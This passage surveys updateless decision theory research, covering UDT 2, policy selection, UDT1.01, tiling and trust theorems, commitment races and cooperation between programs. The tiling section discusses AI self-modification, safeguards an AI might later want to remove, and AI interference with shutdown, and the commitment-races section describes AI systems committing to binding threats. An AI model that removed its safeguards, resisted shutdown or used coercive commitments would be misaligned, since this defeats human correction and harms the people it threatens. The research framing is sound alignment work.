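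This argument rules out a method that works for every agent and every world, but some choices of f may still do well in the agent's actual world. Demski replied to Ngo that one should try to respect human intuitions about what to be updateless about. An AI that is too updateless could give up control to beings that people don't think exist, while one that updates too readily could miss chances to cooperate with distant agents that reason as it does.

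### UDT 2

Dai had already proposed letting the agent decide how long to think. He described this version, UDT 2, in a January 2011 email that he later reposted in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*. It began with a Prisoner's Dilemma between two UDT agents, one of which has vastly more computing time. The slower agent has to decide within 10^100 steps. While the faster one works out the consequences of its options, it is likely to simulate the slower one, learn its move, and defect.

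Dai's remedy is for the slower agent to turn itself into a new program, K. This program simulates both original agents and cooperates only if both turn themselves into K within a time limit. If the faster agent simulates this, it finds that K will defect against it unless it becomes K as well.

UDT 2 generalises this by having the agent choose among programs it could become and count the time it spends deciding as part of the choice. At regular intervals, the agent pauses its mathematical intuition and considers what would follow if it became each possible program at that moment. One option is to think for another interval and then consider the programs again.

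Another of Dai's examples shows why the time matters. Omega runs an exact simulation of the agent for 10^100 steps and predicts one-boxing only if the simulation has taken one box by then. The agent can run for 10^200 steps. If it takes one box after 10^150 steps, the simulation ended before reaching that choice, so the box is empty.

Dai thought UDT 2 also solved Agent Simulates Predictor, but he never formulated the theory precisely and wrote that he was not very happy with it. Early-state policy selection is precisely defined and uses f instead of letting the agent decide when to stop. Demski doesn't expect it to solve any problem that UDT 2 gets wrong. In his follow-up, *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019), he adds that the two differ less than they seem, because an agent with a fixed f can choose a program that computes longer before settling on a strategy.

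An agent that decides for itself when to stop calculating still needs good early beliefs, which logical induction does not guarantee. If it can't recognise how poor its early beliefs are, it may commit to a policy at the first pause. Demski's ideal is an early state of belief that allows for everything later calculation might reveal, so that a policy chosen then responds sensibly to whatever comes up. He reports that nobody has found such a state.

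### Averaging over a sequence of problems

Demski's earlier substitute for updatelessness, in *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions*, is average decision theory. The agent uses all its current knowledge but applies it to a whole sequence of problems. It has a finite list of strategies and a small margin ε. The theory assumes that logical counterfactuals are available, and before each problem the agent uses them to calculate what each strategy would have earned on average so far. It keeps its current strategy unless another strategy's average is higher by more than ε.

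Unlike the results for early-state policy selection, this one is a proved theorem. If each strategy's average converges and the agent can eventually make up for any early mistakes, the agent's own average ends up no more than ε below that of the best strategy. Without this margin, strategies with nearly equal averages could keep overtaking each other, and the agent would switch between them forever. Once the averages have almost stopped moving, no rival can get ahead by ε, so the agent stays with one strategy.

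If the agent plays counterfactual mugging with one digit of pi after another, always paying averages $45 and always refusing averages $0. The agent therefore pays even when it knows that the current digit is even. But if the sequence includes only the rounds where the digit is even, paying averages −$10 and the agent refuses, although each round is the same as before. The choice of sequence now determines the policy, as the prior otherwise would. The theory also does not cover single early decisions whose effects last forever, because the theorem assumes that there are none.

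Demski prefers early-state policy selection because it doesn't depend on placing a problem in an arbitrary sequence. Some of that dependence seems to remain, though, because the early market learns from the problems the agent has really faced. If every mugging so far has involved an even digit, the market will assign a high probability to another even digit, and the agent will choose a policy of refusing.

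### Policies as facts the market can learn about

Even an agent with an ordinary prior and no logical uncertainty needs a way to evaluate a policy. The happy dance problem illustrates the difficulty. An agent has a 50% chance of getting $1,000. If it gets the money, it can do a happy dance, which is embarrassing enough to count as a $100 loss. The agent expects to dance with probability 80% if it gets the money. Dancing has no benefit, so the agent should plan not to dance.

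Suppose the agent treats "if I get the money, I dance" as a material conditional and updates its prior on it. This rules out only the 10% chance of getting the money and not dancing. It leaves the 40% chance of getting the money and dancing and the 50% chance of getting no money, so the expected value is (0.4 ÷ 0.9) × $900 = $400. The opposite conditional rules out getting the money and dancing, and gives (0.1 ÷ 0.6) × $1,000 ≈ $167. The agent decides to dance because refusing makes getting the money seem less likely.

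An observation counterfactual avoids this mistake. It is a statement about what the agent's code would do on a given observation, and it is true or false whether or not the observation occurs. Here, "if I saw the money, I would dance" has an 80% chance of being true whether or not the money is there. Assuming it true or false therefore leaves the chance of money at 50%. Dancing is then worth $450 and not dancing is worth $500. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, the predictor checks what the agent would do on seeing the money, so such a statement is correlated with whether the money is there. But observation counterfactuals don't explain how the agent comes to know about that correlation.

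Demski notes the resemblance to early-state policy selection, where the observation is the list of prices on day n. The statement "The policy for problem x is p" is true or false whatever the later prices are, so the early market can condition on it. The market uses past problems, including the rounds in which the agent explored, to learn how policies correlate with payoffs.

### One problem, many functional forms

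A person who studies a decision problem from outside can put different agents into it and compare their payoffs. For her, the problem has a functional form, meaning that it maps each agent to a payoff. An agent inside the problem has no such function. Its program is fixed, and it is much less clear what "if I had acted differently" refers to.

Demski suspects that theories of logical counterfactuals often assume the outsider's view without saying so. If "counterfactual" can mean almost anything, a theorist can build into it whatever the agent ought to conclude, and hope that someone will define the term properly later. He proposes that the agent simply condition on its own choice, as in evidential decision theory, but from an earlier state of belief. In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, he says that a problem then has a series of functional forms, one for each amount of computation,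 none of which is the correct one.

In Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent could choose its policy from at least two states of belief. Before it has computed the prediction, it expects more money from taking one box, and afterwards it expects more from taking both.

Choosing at the earlier stage does not always make an agent richer, which weakens the objection one could raise that the first form is correct because agents that use it get richer. In a single counterfactual mugging over a digit that is even, an agent that chooses after computing the digit keeps its $10, while one that chose earlier loses it. Demski grants that some stages have most of the properties people want from counterfactuals, but choosing one of those stages means choosing f.

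## Updateless choice with limited computation, and trust in later reasoning

Early-state policy selection compares only a short list of programs, whereas UDT 1.1 compares every policy. Even an agent with an excellent prior and no logical uncertainty would rarely have time to compare them all. *UDT1.01* (Diffractor, 2024) works out how much computation this takes for an agent that makes a series of choices. Suppose the agent chooses between two actions five times and sees one bit, 0 or 1, after each choice. Each choice can depend on all the bits seen so far, so the agent has 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 decision points and 2^31 policies, or about two billion. With ten choices, it has 1,023 decision points and 2^1023 policies, or about 10^308.

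Just describing the problem takes as much space. If other beings can predict the agent, the probability that the next bit is 1 may depend on the agent's whole policy, including what it would do in situations that never arise. A full description then needs a separate probability for every policy at every decision point, or about 67 billion numbers for five choices. UDT 1.1 chooses its policy before observing anything, so its prior must contain all of this information.

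A cleverer search would not help in general, because for any policy there could be an environment that rewards agents that follow it exactly and punishes all others. Learning doesn't help either. If a student has to predict a yes-or-no property of 20-bit strings, and any property is possible, then after seeing half of the million or so strings she still knows nothing about the other half. Diffractor thinks that work on UDT made little progress for a decade because researchers were implicitly asking for an agent that does well however the environment depends on its policy, and no such agent exists. A prior with good guarantees would have to favour some narrower class of environments.

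This explains why nobody can run UDT 1.1 on a sizable problem, but not why the agent still goes wrong in the 5-and-10 problem or Troll Bridge, where it has only two actions.

### Environments where changes of policy add up

Diffractor's narrower class contains environments in which the effects of separate changes to a policy simply add up. Call the bits the agent has seen so far its situation, and let p(s) be the probability that it takes action 1 in situation s. For each situation h, the environment then has a constant c and a list of weights m:

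```
P(next bit is 1 after h)  =  c_h  +  the sum, over all situations s, of  m_h(s) × p(s)
```

Changing what the agent does in s has the same effect on this probability whatever it does elsewhere. Five choices now require 31 × 32 = 992 numbers instead of 67 billion, and ten choices require about a million. The same form can approximate an environment outside the class near a given policy, as a tangent line approximates a curve, but the approximation may be poor for large changes to the policy.

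The influence of s on what happens at h is the absolute value of m_h(s), and these values together make up the influence measure of h. In XOR blackmail, the letter arrives with probability 0.99 if the owner would pay and 0.01 if she would refuse. Her choice on reading the letter therefore has an influence of 0.98 on whether it arrives.

Measures of influence help with an old worry about UDT, that an agent could spend its whole life acting on a foolish early belief, such as that lizards run the world and reward certain policies. As a rough test, Diffractor compares the probability of reaching a situation with that situation's influence on some earlier event. The agent mostly tries to do well in its current situation if the probability is larger, and mostly acts for the sake of the earlier event if the influence is larger.

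In this class, the second case has to be rare. If the agent switches every action from the one that makes an observation least likely to the one that makes it most likely, the observation's probability rises by the sum of all the influences on it. A probability can't rise by more than 1, so that sum is at most 1. The probabilities of all the situations whose influence exceeds their probability therefore also add up to at most 1. On average, the agent reaches such a situation no more than once for each earlier event.

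The environment that punishes any departure from one policy breaks this limit, because every situation in it strongly influences the same early outcome. The limit also applies only on average, so the agent might keep following its early beliefs forever on a history that it considered very improbable.

### Improving a policy a little at a time

Even when probabilities add up in this way, payoffs may not. In Diffractor's Surprise Game, the agent can take a safe 0.5 or fight a monster. Fighting pays 1 if the monster is unprepared and 0 if it is prepared, and the monster is prepared with exactly the probability p that the agent fights. The expected payoff is:

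```
0.5 × (1 − p)  +  p × (1 − p)   =   0.5 + 0.5p − p²
```

The best p is 1/4, which earns 0.5625. The agent can't tell whether fighting a little more often would help unless it knows how often it already fights. More generally, the value of an action in one situation can depend on what the agent does in many others.

Diffractor therefore looks for steady improvement instead of the best policy. The agent predicts its own policy, works out which action it would gain most from taking slightly more often, and takes that action. In the Surprise Game, it fights when it predicts that p is below 1/4 and plays safe when it predicts that p is above 1/4. If a logical inductor makes the predictions, they should settle very close to 1/4, just as the price of "Contrary shows heads" settles near $0.50, and the agent ends up fighting about a quarter of the time.

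The weakness is that the agent may stop at a policy that no small change would improve, even though a large change would. For example, an agent facing the two buttons still presses red if it expects to press red in the other round with probability above 2/3. Diffractor hopes that agents rarely get stuck this way when there are very many situations, because training neural networks by small improvements works well in practice. Nobody has proved anything like this for updateless agents.

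### Observations that no plan covers

An agent with limited time also learns things it could not have planned for. Diffractor calls an observation plannable if the agent could have written down a response to it in advance, such as "if the letter comes, refuse". Unplanned observations are the results of the agent's own thinking, like an estimate of how much refusing is worth. These estimates affect what the agent does, but it has no responses to them written down in advance.

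Adding entries for them doesn't solve the problem, because to choose a good response to each possible estimate, the agent would have to estimate how well each response does, and those new estimates would also be unplanned observations. Demski's approach of treating a logical inductor's whole price list as the observation has the same problem, because choosing a policy for all possible price lists takes further calculation.

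Observations the agent didn't plan for are also useful, which is the case for leaving some choices until later. Someone who has to call a coin toss in advance is right half the time, but would always be right if they could see the result first. An agent that fixes its responses in advance gives up this advantage for everything it didn't foresee. Diffractor asks that an updateless agent at least never do worse, by its own judgment, than if it had committed to some action based only on the observations it could plan for, so that being able to think never leaves it worse off.

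UDT1.01 is an attempt to meet this demand. For each action, the agent adds up four kinds of effect, and for most of them it consults an earlier state of its own beliefs:

| Effect of the action | Whose estimate the agent uses |
|---|---|
| Causal: on the future of this branch | its present self |
| Retrocausal: on earlier events, through predictions of the action | the earlier self that was about to see those events |
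| Cross-branch: on branches the agent is not in | the latest earlier self that did not know which branch it would be in |
| Correction for choices that the earlier self expects the later self to get wrong | the earlier self |

In counterfactual mugging after the coin lands heads, the causal effect of paying is a loss of $10. The agent calculates the cross-branch effect using its beliefs from just before the flip, when paying on heads would bring in $100 on tails. Weighting each branch by its probability of one half gives paying a score of $45, as before, so the agent pays. It would refuse, however, if it now found that it needed the $10 for something worth $1,000, because the weighted causal effect would then fall to −$500.

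The agent uses the *latest* suitable earlier self because later selves know more. A self that already knew how the coin had landed would see no point in paying, and a much earlier one would have preferred to defer to a better-informed successor. This determines how early to choose, which early-state policy selection leaves to the function f. The answer differs for each effect, and the agent must know when it learned a given fact. That time is clear for a coin but much less so for a digit of pi that the agent gradually works out.

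The correction term surprised Diffractor, who had not included it in a first attempt. It matters when committing early has an effect that making the same decision later would not. For example, an opponent may be able to see a commitment the agent makes now but be too simple to predict what the agent would decide later. The later self would ignore the value of having committed, so the earlier self adjusts for that value.

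Diffractor argues that, whatever method an agent uses to respond to a plannable situation, if the agent occasionally replaces it with another algorithm, no other algorithm is a better replacement than UDT1.01. The argument needs assumptions that Diffractor considers worryingly strong. It also covers only such small changes, so UDT1.01 can get stuck at the same dead ends as before.

The method takes less computation than UDT 1.1 but still takes a lot. An earlier self can believe that a later action helps it without knowing exactly how. For example, it can believe that a habit of keeping secrets is useful in general without listing the situations in which it is. For ten choices, this reduces the million or so numbers to roughly a thousand, but the count still doubles with each further choice. Grouping similar situations would make the count manageable, but Diffractor doesn't know a principled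 way to group them.

The sequence was planned as ten posts, with the full algorithm in the eighth, but its index lists only the first five. Those five describe the four effects in words, without the exact formula or the proof.

### Asking an earlier self a new question

An agent that consults its earlier selves will need their beliefs about situations they never considered. An ordinary logical inductor can't provide these, because each day it prices only finitely many sentences and has to find all of those prices together. The fifth post, *UDT1.01 Logical Inductors and Implicit Beliefs*, redesigns the market so that the agent can later work out the price any sentence would have had on an earlier day.

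The post describes a hotel with infinitely many floors, with sentences of length n on floor n. Each day, a trader takes its money from the ground floor and walks up. On each floor it can bet on that floor's sentences, but it may look only at prices from that day or earlier for sentences on that floor or below. It leaves some money on the floor for the next day and carries the rest up. The agent therefore has to solve only finitely many problems of limited size to find the price of a sentence. Traders cannot overspend, because on each floor they can bet only the money they have there.

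The earlier self also needs some time to think about each question, but with too much time it could calculate the trillionth digit of pi and would no longer be uncertain about it. The post proposes a thinking time proportional to the length of the question. The question about the trillionth digit is short, so the earlier self stays uncertain and the agent pays Omega. If Omega instead bets on whether 206,892,346 is even, the earlier self sees the answer at once and the agent keeps its money.

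This proposal is unusually definite about which mathematical facts an agent should be updateless about, but its answer depends on how Omega words the question. If Omega spent months naming a position in pi as "one plus one plus one" and so on, the earlier self would have time to compute the digit, and the agent would refuse. The post accepts this result.

Diffractor did not manage to combine such a market with UDT1.01, and *UDT1.01 Logical Inductors and Implicit Beliefs* describes several obstacles. Traders on low floors can't react to prices on high ones, which rules out some of the bets that would keep the market's beliefs consistent over time. One of these bets was part of the argument that an agent would want to rewrite itself to use UDT1.01.

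Another obstacle is that a price can be extreme even when traders have staked very little money on it. The market might therefore assign a large influence to many situations, which locks in bad early decisions. An auction might prevent this by making traders stake a substantial sum before they could claim that a situation matters, but how to build one is an open problem.

Prices for very long sentences will also be unreliable. A trader that corrects them has to wait a very long time to get its money back, so on most days it has nothing to bet with. An agent in the far future should therefore expect its earliest selves' opinions about its situation to be worthless. It can safely ignore those opinions only if those earliest selves also believe that its actions hardly affect them.

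### When an agent trusts its later choices

An agent that expects its later self to choose badly has a reason to modify that self. A property of an agent tiles if the agent has no wish to change it later. Demski and colleagues define tiling through trust, where an agent trusts its later self if it would not prefer to modify that self, given the chance. Causal decision theory fails this test in Newcomb's problem, because a causal agent that expects to meet the predictor would modify itself to take one box.

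*Seeking Collaborators* treats tiling as a severe test that can eliminate otherwise attractive decision theories. Tiling also matters in practice, because a safeguard is of little use if the AI will later want to remove it. The same definition of trust can apply between people and AI systems. People who trusted an AI would not want to change its decisions, and an AI that trusted people would not interfere when they decided to shut it down. According to MATS, Demski's current work on trust between logical inductors uses one inductor to represent human progress in science and philosophy and the other to represent progress by AI.

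In early research on tiling, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that act only on proofs. Such an agent would like to prove that whatever its successor proves is true, but Löb's theorem prevents this if both use the same axioms. Stuart Armstrong noticed the same year that the obstacle does not apply to probabilistic reasoning, but he did not prove that any probabilistic agent tiles. A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators* prefers the probabilistic approach because it can establish that a system is safe overall without a proof about every action.

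Demski and colleagues prove such results for UDT. In their model, a self-modifying action forces the agent to respond in a certain way to some other observation. Each self-modifying action has a harmless look-alike. For example, a robot might only pretend to solder its own circuits. If we replace every self-modification in a policy with its look-alike, and add the responses that the self-modifications would have forced, we get the *effective* policy, which looks the same from the outside but modifies nothing.

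### Trust without a later decision

UDT 1.1 needs only one assumption, Policy Fairness, which is that two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. Under this assumption, an environment may punish an agent for walking east, since it could have walked west, but not for being written in C++ or for how it reached its decision. Some such assumption is necessary, because an environment could otherwise punish agents for not modifying themselves.

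Every self-modifying policy has the same value as its effective policy, which is also on the agent's list and involves no self-modification. This proves that the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

This result about trust is nearly trivial, because UDT 1.1 chooses all its responses in a single calculation and has no later decisions to trust or distrust. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had proposed the Vingean principle, that a theory of trust should allow for an agent that can't predict what its later self will do. An agent that could list its best response to each of 10^300 situations would not need to trust its later self, but no real agent can do that.

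UDT 1.0 chooses each response when the need arises, so it does have later decisions to consider, and in some problems it has a good reason to modify itself. In the two-button problem, an agent that expects to press red next time would prefer to press green now and force itself to press green again, which guarantees $10. Demski and colleagues rule out such cases with an assumption called Policy Coordination, which says that if a whole policy is at least as good as the agent's actual one, then each action in that policy, judged separately, must look at least as good as the action the agent actually takes. The two-button problem violates this assumption because pressing green twice is the better policy, but a single press of green looks worse to an agent that expects to press red next time.

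Given Policy Fairness and Policy Coordination, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. The effective version of its own policy is exactly as good as the policy itself, so each action in the effective version must look at least as good as the one it replaces. But the theorem assumes most of what it should explain. The agent trusts its later choices because the theorem assumes that its choices fit together well, not because of how it makes them.

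### Trust based on knowing one's own procedure

A further theorem about UDT 1.0 has the agent reason about its own procedure. It needs five assumptions:

- **Limited Self-Modification.** A self-modifying action changes the response to exactly one other observation, and cannot force another self-modification.
- **Fine-Grained Fairness.** Modifying itself is worth the same to the agent as performing the look-alike action, given that it would make the forced response anyway.
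- **Knowledge of Decision Procedure.** The agent is certain that it will take whichever action UDT 1.0 selects, though it need not know which action that is.
- **Action Coordination.** The agent is certain that the later action UDT 1.0 selects by itself is also the later half of the best *pair* of actions, one for now and one for later.
- **Faith in Joint Argmax.** Suppose the agent is told only that its later action will be the one in the best pair. If it then makes its best choice for now, it expects to do at least as well as the best pair would do.

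The proof compares modifying with leaving the later choice open:

```
value of modifying
  =  value of the look-alike now and the forced action later    Fine-Grained Fairness
  ≤  value of the best pair of actions                          nothing beats the best
  ≤  value of the best action now, given that the later
     action is the one in the best pair                         Faith in Joint Argmax
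  =  value of the best action now, given that the later
     action is whatever UDT 1.0 selects                         Action Coordination
  =  value of the best action now                               Knowledge of Decision Procedure
```

Both the "best action now" and the present action in the best pair are always chosen from actions that don't modify the agent, so the agent has no reason to modify itself. This is much closer to ordinary trust, because the agent relies on how its later self will choose without having to know the choice.

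The weak point is Faith in Joint Argmax. Suppose the agent's own prior values one later action at 10 and another at 4, but the agent hasn't worked out which it will select. It might value "whatever I select" at only 7. Forcing the action worth 10 would then look better than leaving the choice open, even though the agent would have selected that action anyway. To avoid this, the agent has to value its later choice at 10 or more before it has identified the choice. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before knowing what it is, and concede that it almost violates the Vingean principle.

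They also consider the limits on self-modification severe, and expect that a better theorem could relax them, but not completely. An agent that learns from experience can't learn whether a permanent change to itself was good, since it never reaches a time when it has seen all the consequences. The proof also puts expectations inside other expectations, which requires a probability distribution that can describe itself. Paul Christiano and colleagues constructed something of this kind in 2013, but no computer could run it.

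A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, lets the agent undervalue its later choice, provided that the average shortfall shrinks to zero as it learns. It also replaces the original proof's four uses of logical omniscience with a single condition on the agent's inductor. In the example, the agent could value its choice at 7 instead of 10 for a while, so long as such gaps became small or rare. This is a far more reasonable requirement for a limited agent. But the average can approach zero even if the gap is large on occasional days, and on any one of those days the agent could make an irreversible change to itself.

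## Several updateless agents in one game

An agent that trusts its later choices can coordinate with itself, but it still has to deal with other players, whose goals and beliefs may differ from its own. In Slepnev's number game, described earlier, two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10, and each earns their own number in dollars if the sum is at most 10. A human who writes 9 earns more than a UDT agent that can simulate her, because the agent predicts the 9 and writes 1.

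### Why the better predictor loses

Any two numbers that add up to 10 form an equilibrium, because neither player can gain by changing only their own number. But the players prefer different equilibria, and whoever treats the other's number as fixed gets only what is left. The agent can prove that the human will write 9 regardless of what it writes, so it writes 1. The human can work out that writing 9 will earn her $9 without running the agent, because she only needs to know that it picks the best answer to whatever she writes.

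Always writing 5 would have earned the agent more if the other player had known about that policy, because she would then have written 5 too. But she has heard only that UDT is good at prediction. If she writes 9 for that reason, an agent that always writes 5 gets nothing. Committing to a number helps only against players who can find out about the commitment and adjust.

### Chicken and the race to commit

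In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each either swerves or drives straight. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 0. If both go straight, they crash and get −10 each. If both swerve, each gets something between −1 and 0. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) describes a version in which Alice faces a predictor, who moves first but foresees how she will respond.

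If Alice would swerve on seeing the predictor go straight, the predictor goes straight and she gets −1. If she would go straight regardless, the predictor swerves and she gets 0. An updateful Alice can't follow the second policy, because once she has seen the predictor go straight, she gets −1 by swerving and −10 by crashing. An updateless Alice compares the two policies beforehand and always goes straight. Any opponent who works out her policy and then chooses the best response to it will swerve.

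Proof-based UDT does badly here, as it does in the number game. Commenters on *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* discussed a version that swerves unless it can prove that its opponent will. One commenter would go straight against this agent even if it had vastly more computing power, because it would simulate its opponent, find that the opponent doesn't swerve, and swerve itself. The commenter who had proposed this version accepted the prediction. A human who assumes that PA is consistent can predict the agent better than the agent can predict itself.

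The advantage disappears when both drivers try to use it. Suppose each can commit to going straight before learning anything about the other, and each expects to swerve if it waits. Committing is worth −10 times the probability that the other driver has also committed, so it looks better than waiting whenever that probability is below 10%. Two drivers who each put the probability at 5% will both commit, expecting to lose 0.5 on average, but each will lose 10.

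*The Commitment Races problem* (Daniel Kokotajlo, 2019) describes how commitment races arise among agents that judge actions only by their expected consequences and ignore how the situation came about. Kokotajlo calls these agents bullies, because they threaten anyone who they think might give in without retaliating, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats unless their reputation matters enough. Each of them therefore gains by committing before the others do. A commitment counts as earlier if the agent had learned less about the others when it committed, regardless of clock time. Going updateless is like making a great many commitments at once.

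The agents would all do better if everyone thought for longer first, but each does better by committing sooner. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that commit early to punishing bullies and later find that they disagree about what bullying is. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Suppose A can gain any amount a up to 10, which leaves B with at most 10 − a/2:

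| Standard of fairness | A gains | B gains |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 10 | 5 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 6.67 | 6.67 |

If A has committed to the first standard and B to the second, A demands 10 and B demands 6.67, which together exceed the amount available. Each regards the other as a bully and carries out its punishment.

Kokotajlo argues that even clever agents may fall into this, because the pressure to commit is there from the start and they may give in to it before they are clever enough to see the danger. He grants that damaging fights are fairly rare among people, but people find it hard to bind themselves. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. A program could make such a threat binding by editing its own code. He is not certain that commitment races are a big problem, but he thinks the stakes justify more thought.

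*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued that an agent can avoid being influenced by not simulating the other side until it has committed. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. The remaining claim is that if both sides race and their commitments overlap a little, the proposal would keep the overlap from escalating into disaster.

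### Choosing without looking

Demski's objection in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* covers more than bullying. An updateless agent in effect moves first against an updateful player, but two updateless agents have to move at the same time. He compares them to people who write their decisions on slips of paper and aren't allowed to peek. Agents with other decision theories also have to choose simultaneously, but they can use past experience to guess which equilibrium they are in. An updateless agent doesn't use that experience until it has chosen a policy.

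Choosing a policy is also harder than choosing an action. The number game has only 11 actions, but 11^11 (about 285 billion) rules for answering the other player's number. An agent that wants to fix its rule first must choose from this much larger set in less time. The rule also has to be simple enough for the other player to predict. Demski calls the result "a race to make the most uninformed decision".

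An updateless agent can coordinate with itself because all its possible future selves share one prior, but two separate agents may have different priors. Demski sees the same difficulty in moral theories that ask people to agree on principles from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their own place in society. People with similar experience tend to have similar beliefs, but if they set that experience aside, they have no reason to think that they all share a prior.

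Slepnev replied that games with several players have no best player, because how well a player does depends on who else is playing. For any program in the Prisoner's Dilemma, someone can write another that tries to defect against only that program. Demski agrees that no strategy is best against everyone. But no strategy is best in every single-player environment either, and decision theory can still identify the best strategy there given the agent's uncertainty. He wants a theory of games that does the same. The usual notion of equilibrium doesn't, because it assumes that the players somehow know which equilibrium they are in.

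### Logical time

An agent may gain experience of a game without playing it. Suppose a chess player considers moving her bishop, plays out the rest of the game in her head, loses, and decides against the move. The imagined game affected the real one, so Demski describes the real game as later in "logical time". He uses the term informally to think about which calculations depend on which others. An agent that predicts another places itself later in logical time than the other, which is a disadvantage in Chicken.

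Agents can study simpler versions of the game they face, including the same game between players who have had less time to think. Demski concludes that agents who learn to predict each other this way are in effect playing a repeated game, even if they meet only once. They can reward and punish each other for what happened in earlier rounds.

FairBot, which cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates, fits this picture. One standard way to calculate what such programs do is to work in rounds, where "PA proves φ" counts as true in a round if φ was true in every earlier round. The first round has no earlier rounds, so there PA counts as proving everything. A program's actual move is the one it settles on:

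| Pairing | Round 1 | Round 2 onwards |
|---|---|---|
| FairBot against FairBot | both cooperate | both cooperate |
| FairBot against a program that always defects | FairBot cooperates, the other defects | both defect |
| Two programs that defect if PA proves the other defects | both defect | both defect |

FairBot therefore plays grim trigger, a repeated-game strategy that cooperates until the opponent defects, then defects forever. The last row matches the earlier result that two programs with the opposite default defect.

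Repetition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. According to the folk theorem of game theory, a repeated game has a huge number of equilibria, some of them very bad. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, they range from cooperating in every round to defecting in nearly all of them. Demski compares the players' new situation to a stag hunt, in which two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but a hunter who tries it alone gets nothing and would have done better catching a hare. Similarly, each player is willing to cooperate if it expects the other to.

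Demski presents all this as intuition rather than proof. An agent's expectations summarise many earlier games, so its behaviour can't easily depend on one particular round the way grim trigger's does. Learning to play a single game by repeating it is also odd, because a learner could drive straight in every practice round of Chicken until the other player learned to swerve, and then it would no longer be practising for a single game. Still, if agents settle on an equilibrium by learning, they have to update on something. He thinks they could update on calculations alone and stay updateless about observations.

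### Predictions in place of proofs

FairBot needs proofs, but most agents will have only predictions. An agent could instead cooperate with the same probability that it expects its opponent to cooperate, but two such agents could predict each other correctly at any shared probability, including zero. NicerBot, which Garrabrant describes in *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* (2017), adds a small fixed amount ε to the probability it expects from its opponent, up to a maximum of 100%. Two NicerBots that predict each other correctly must both cooperate with 100% probability, because at any lower probability each would have to cooperate more often than the other.

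This is not an equilibrium. Under the usual payoffs, a player who cooperates with probability p against an opponent who cooperates with probability q earns 1 + 2q − p on average. If the opponent is NicerBot, q is p + ε, up to a maximum of 1:

```
p up to 1 − ε:     1 + 2(p + ε) − p  =  1 + p + 2ε     rises with p
p above 1 − ε:     1 + 2 − p         =  3 − p          falls as p rises
```

The best reply to NicerBot is to cooperate with probability 1 − ε, which earns 2 + ε, whereas always cooperating earns 2. If ε is 0.01, a player who defects 1% of the time earns 2.01, because NicerBot still cooperates every time. Oesterheld's program that stops at random doesn't have this flaw. It cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p, where p is the probability that the opponent cooperates, so any chance that the opponent defects makes the program less likely to cooperate.

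Garrabrant's alternative is ProbabilisticFairBot. Each player receives a randomly sampled prediction of the other's move, along with the prediction the other received about the first player, and so on. ProbabilisticFairBot copies the predicted move, and cooperates if it gets no prediction. To calculate the outcome, one picks a player at random to move without a prediction, gives that move to the other player as a prediction, and continues back and forth. Two ProbabilisticFairBots always cooperate with each other. ProbabilisticFairBot never cooperates more often than its opponent, so no opponent can exploit it.

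The starting move determines which equilibrium the programs reach. If both defected when they had no prediction, they would defect throughout the run. A commenter also objected that real agents have no oracle to supply these samples. Each agent would first need a proof that the other follows the scheme, and agents that can find such proofs could use the same kind of proof to cooperate directly.

### Open-minded updatelessness

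Another response is to stay updateless but allow the prior to improve. Macé, Clifton and Kollin focus on possibilities that an agent's prior leaves out because the agent has never thought of them. Suppose Alice plans to go straight whatever the predictor does. She sees the predictor go straight, and only then realises that some predictors might be crazy and go straight regardless of what she will do.

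A closed-minded updateless agent ignores the discovery and crashes. An open-minded one works out what prior it should have had at the start, given what it can now conceive of, and follows the best policy under that prior. If c is the prior probability that the predictor is crazy, going straight is worth −10c and swerving is worth −1, so an open-minded Alice swerves if c is above 10%. She would swerve if c were 50%, since going straight would be worth −5, but at 5% it would be worth −0.5 and she would go straight, even though she can see the other car coming straight at her. An updateful agent would swerve in both cases.

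A predictor can exploit this open-mindedness. If a sane predictor knows that Alice would set c above 10%, it can go straight to make her think of crazy predictors. She then swerves and gets −1, whereas a closed-minded Alice would have got 0. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always both follow the best policy under its revised prior and be safe from this kind of exploitation. They prefer the best policy. An open-minded agent might still want to become closed-minded if, for example, other agents found a closed-minded policy easier to simulate, because that would make the policy a more effective commitment. The same incentive drives commitment races.

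Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) develops his idea that the hypotheses in a prior should bargain with one another. Its example is an AI that thinks people are equally likely to value rainbows or puppies. The rainbow hypothesis assigns 100 to each world where the AI makes rainbows, and the puppy hypothesis assigns 90 to each world where it makes puppies. Each hypothesis counts both worlds, including the one where the other hypothesis is true. Always making rainbows then has an expected value of 0.5 × 200 = 100, while making whatever people turn out to value has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 90 = 95. So an AI using UDT makes rainbows in both worlds, even after learning that people value puppies.

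Geometric UDT starts from what each hypothesis would get if the agent updated, which is 100 for rainbows and 90 for puppies. It then picks the policy that maximises the product of the two hypotheses' gains over that starting point. This rules out making only rainbows, which would leave the puppy hypothesis with nothing. The method fails if two hypotheses have exactly opposed utilities. Neither can then gain without the other losing, so the product is zero for every policy that makes neither worse off, and the method can't choose between those policies. One commenter defended the original answer of making only rainbows, since neither hypothesis's utility depends on which world it is in and rainbows are easier to make.

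This bargaining takes place within one agent's prior. Demski suggested in 2019 that carefully built priors might be more likely to match between agents, which would help the agents coordinate, but he said it was unclear whether this would work.

### Partial updatelessness and bargaining

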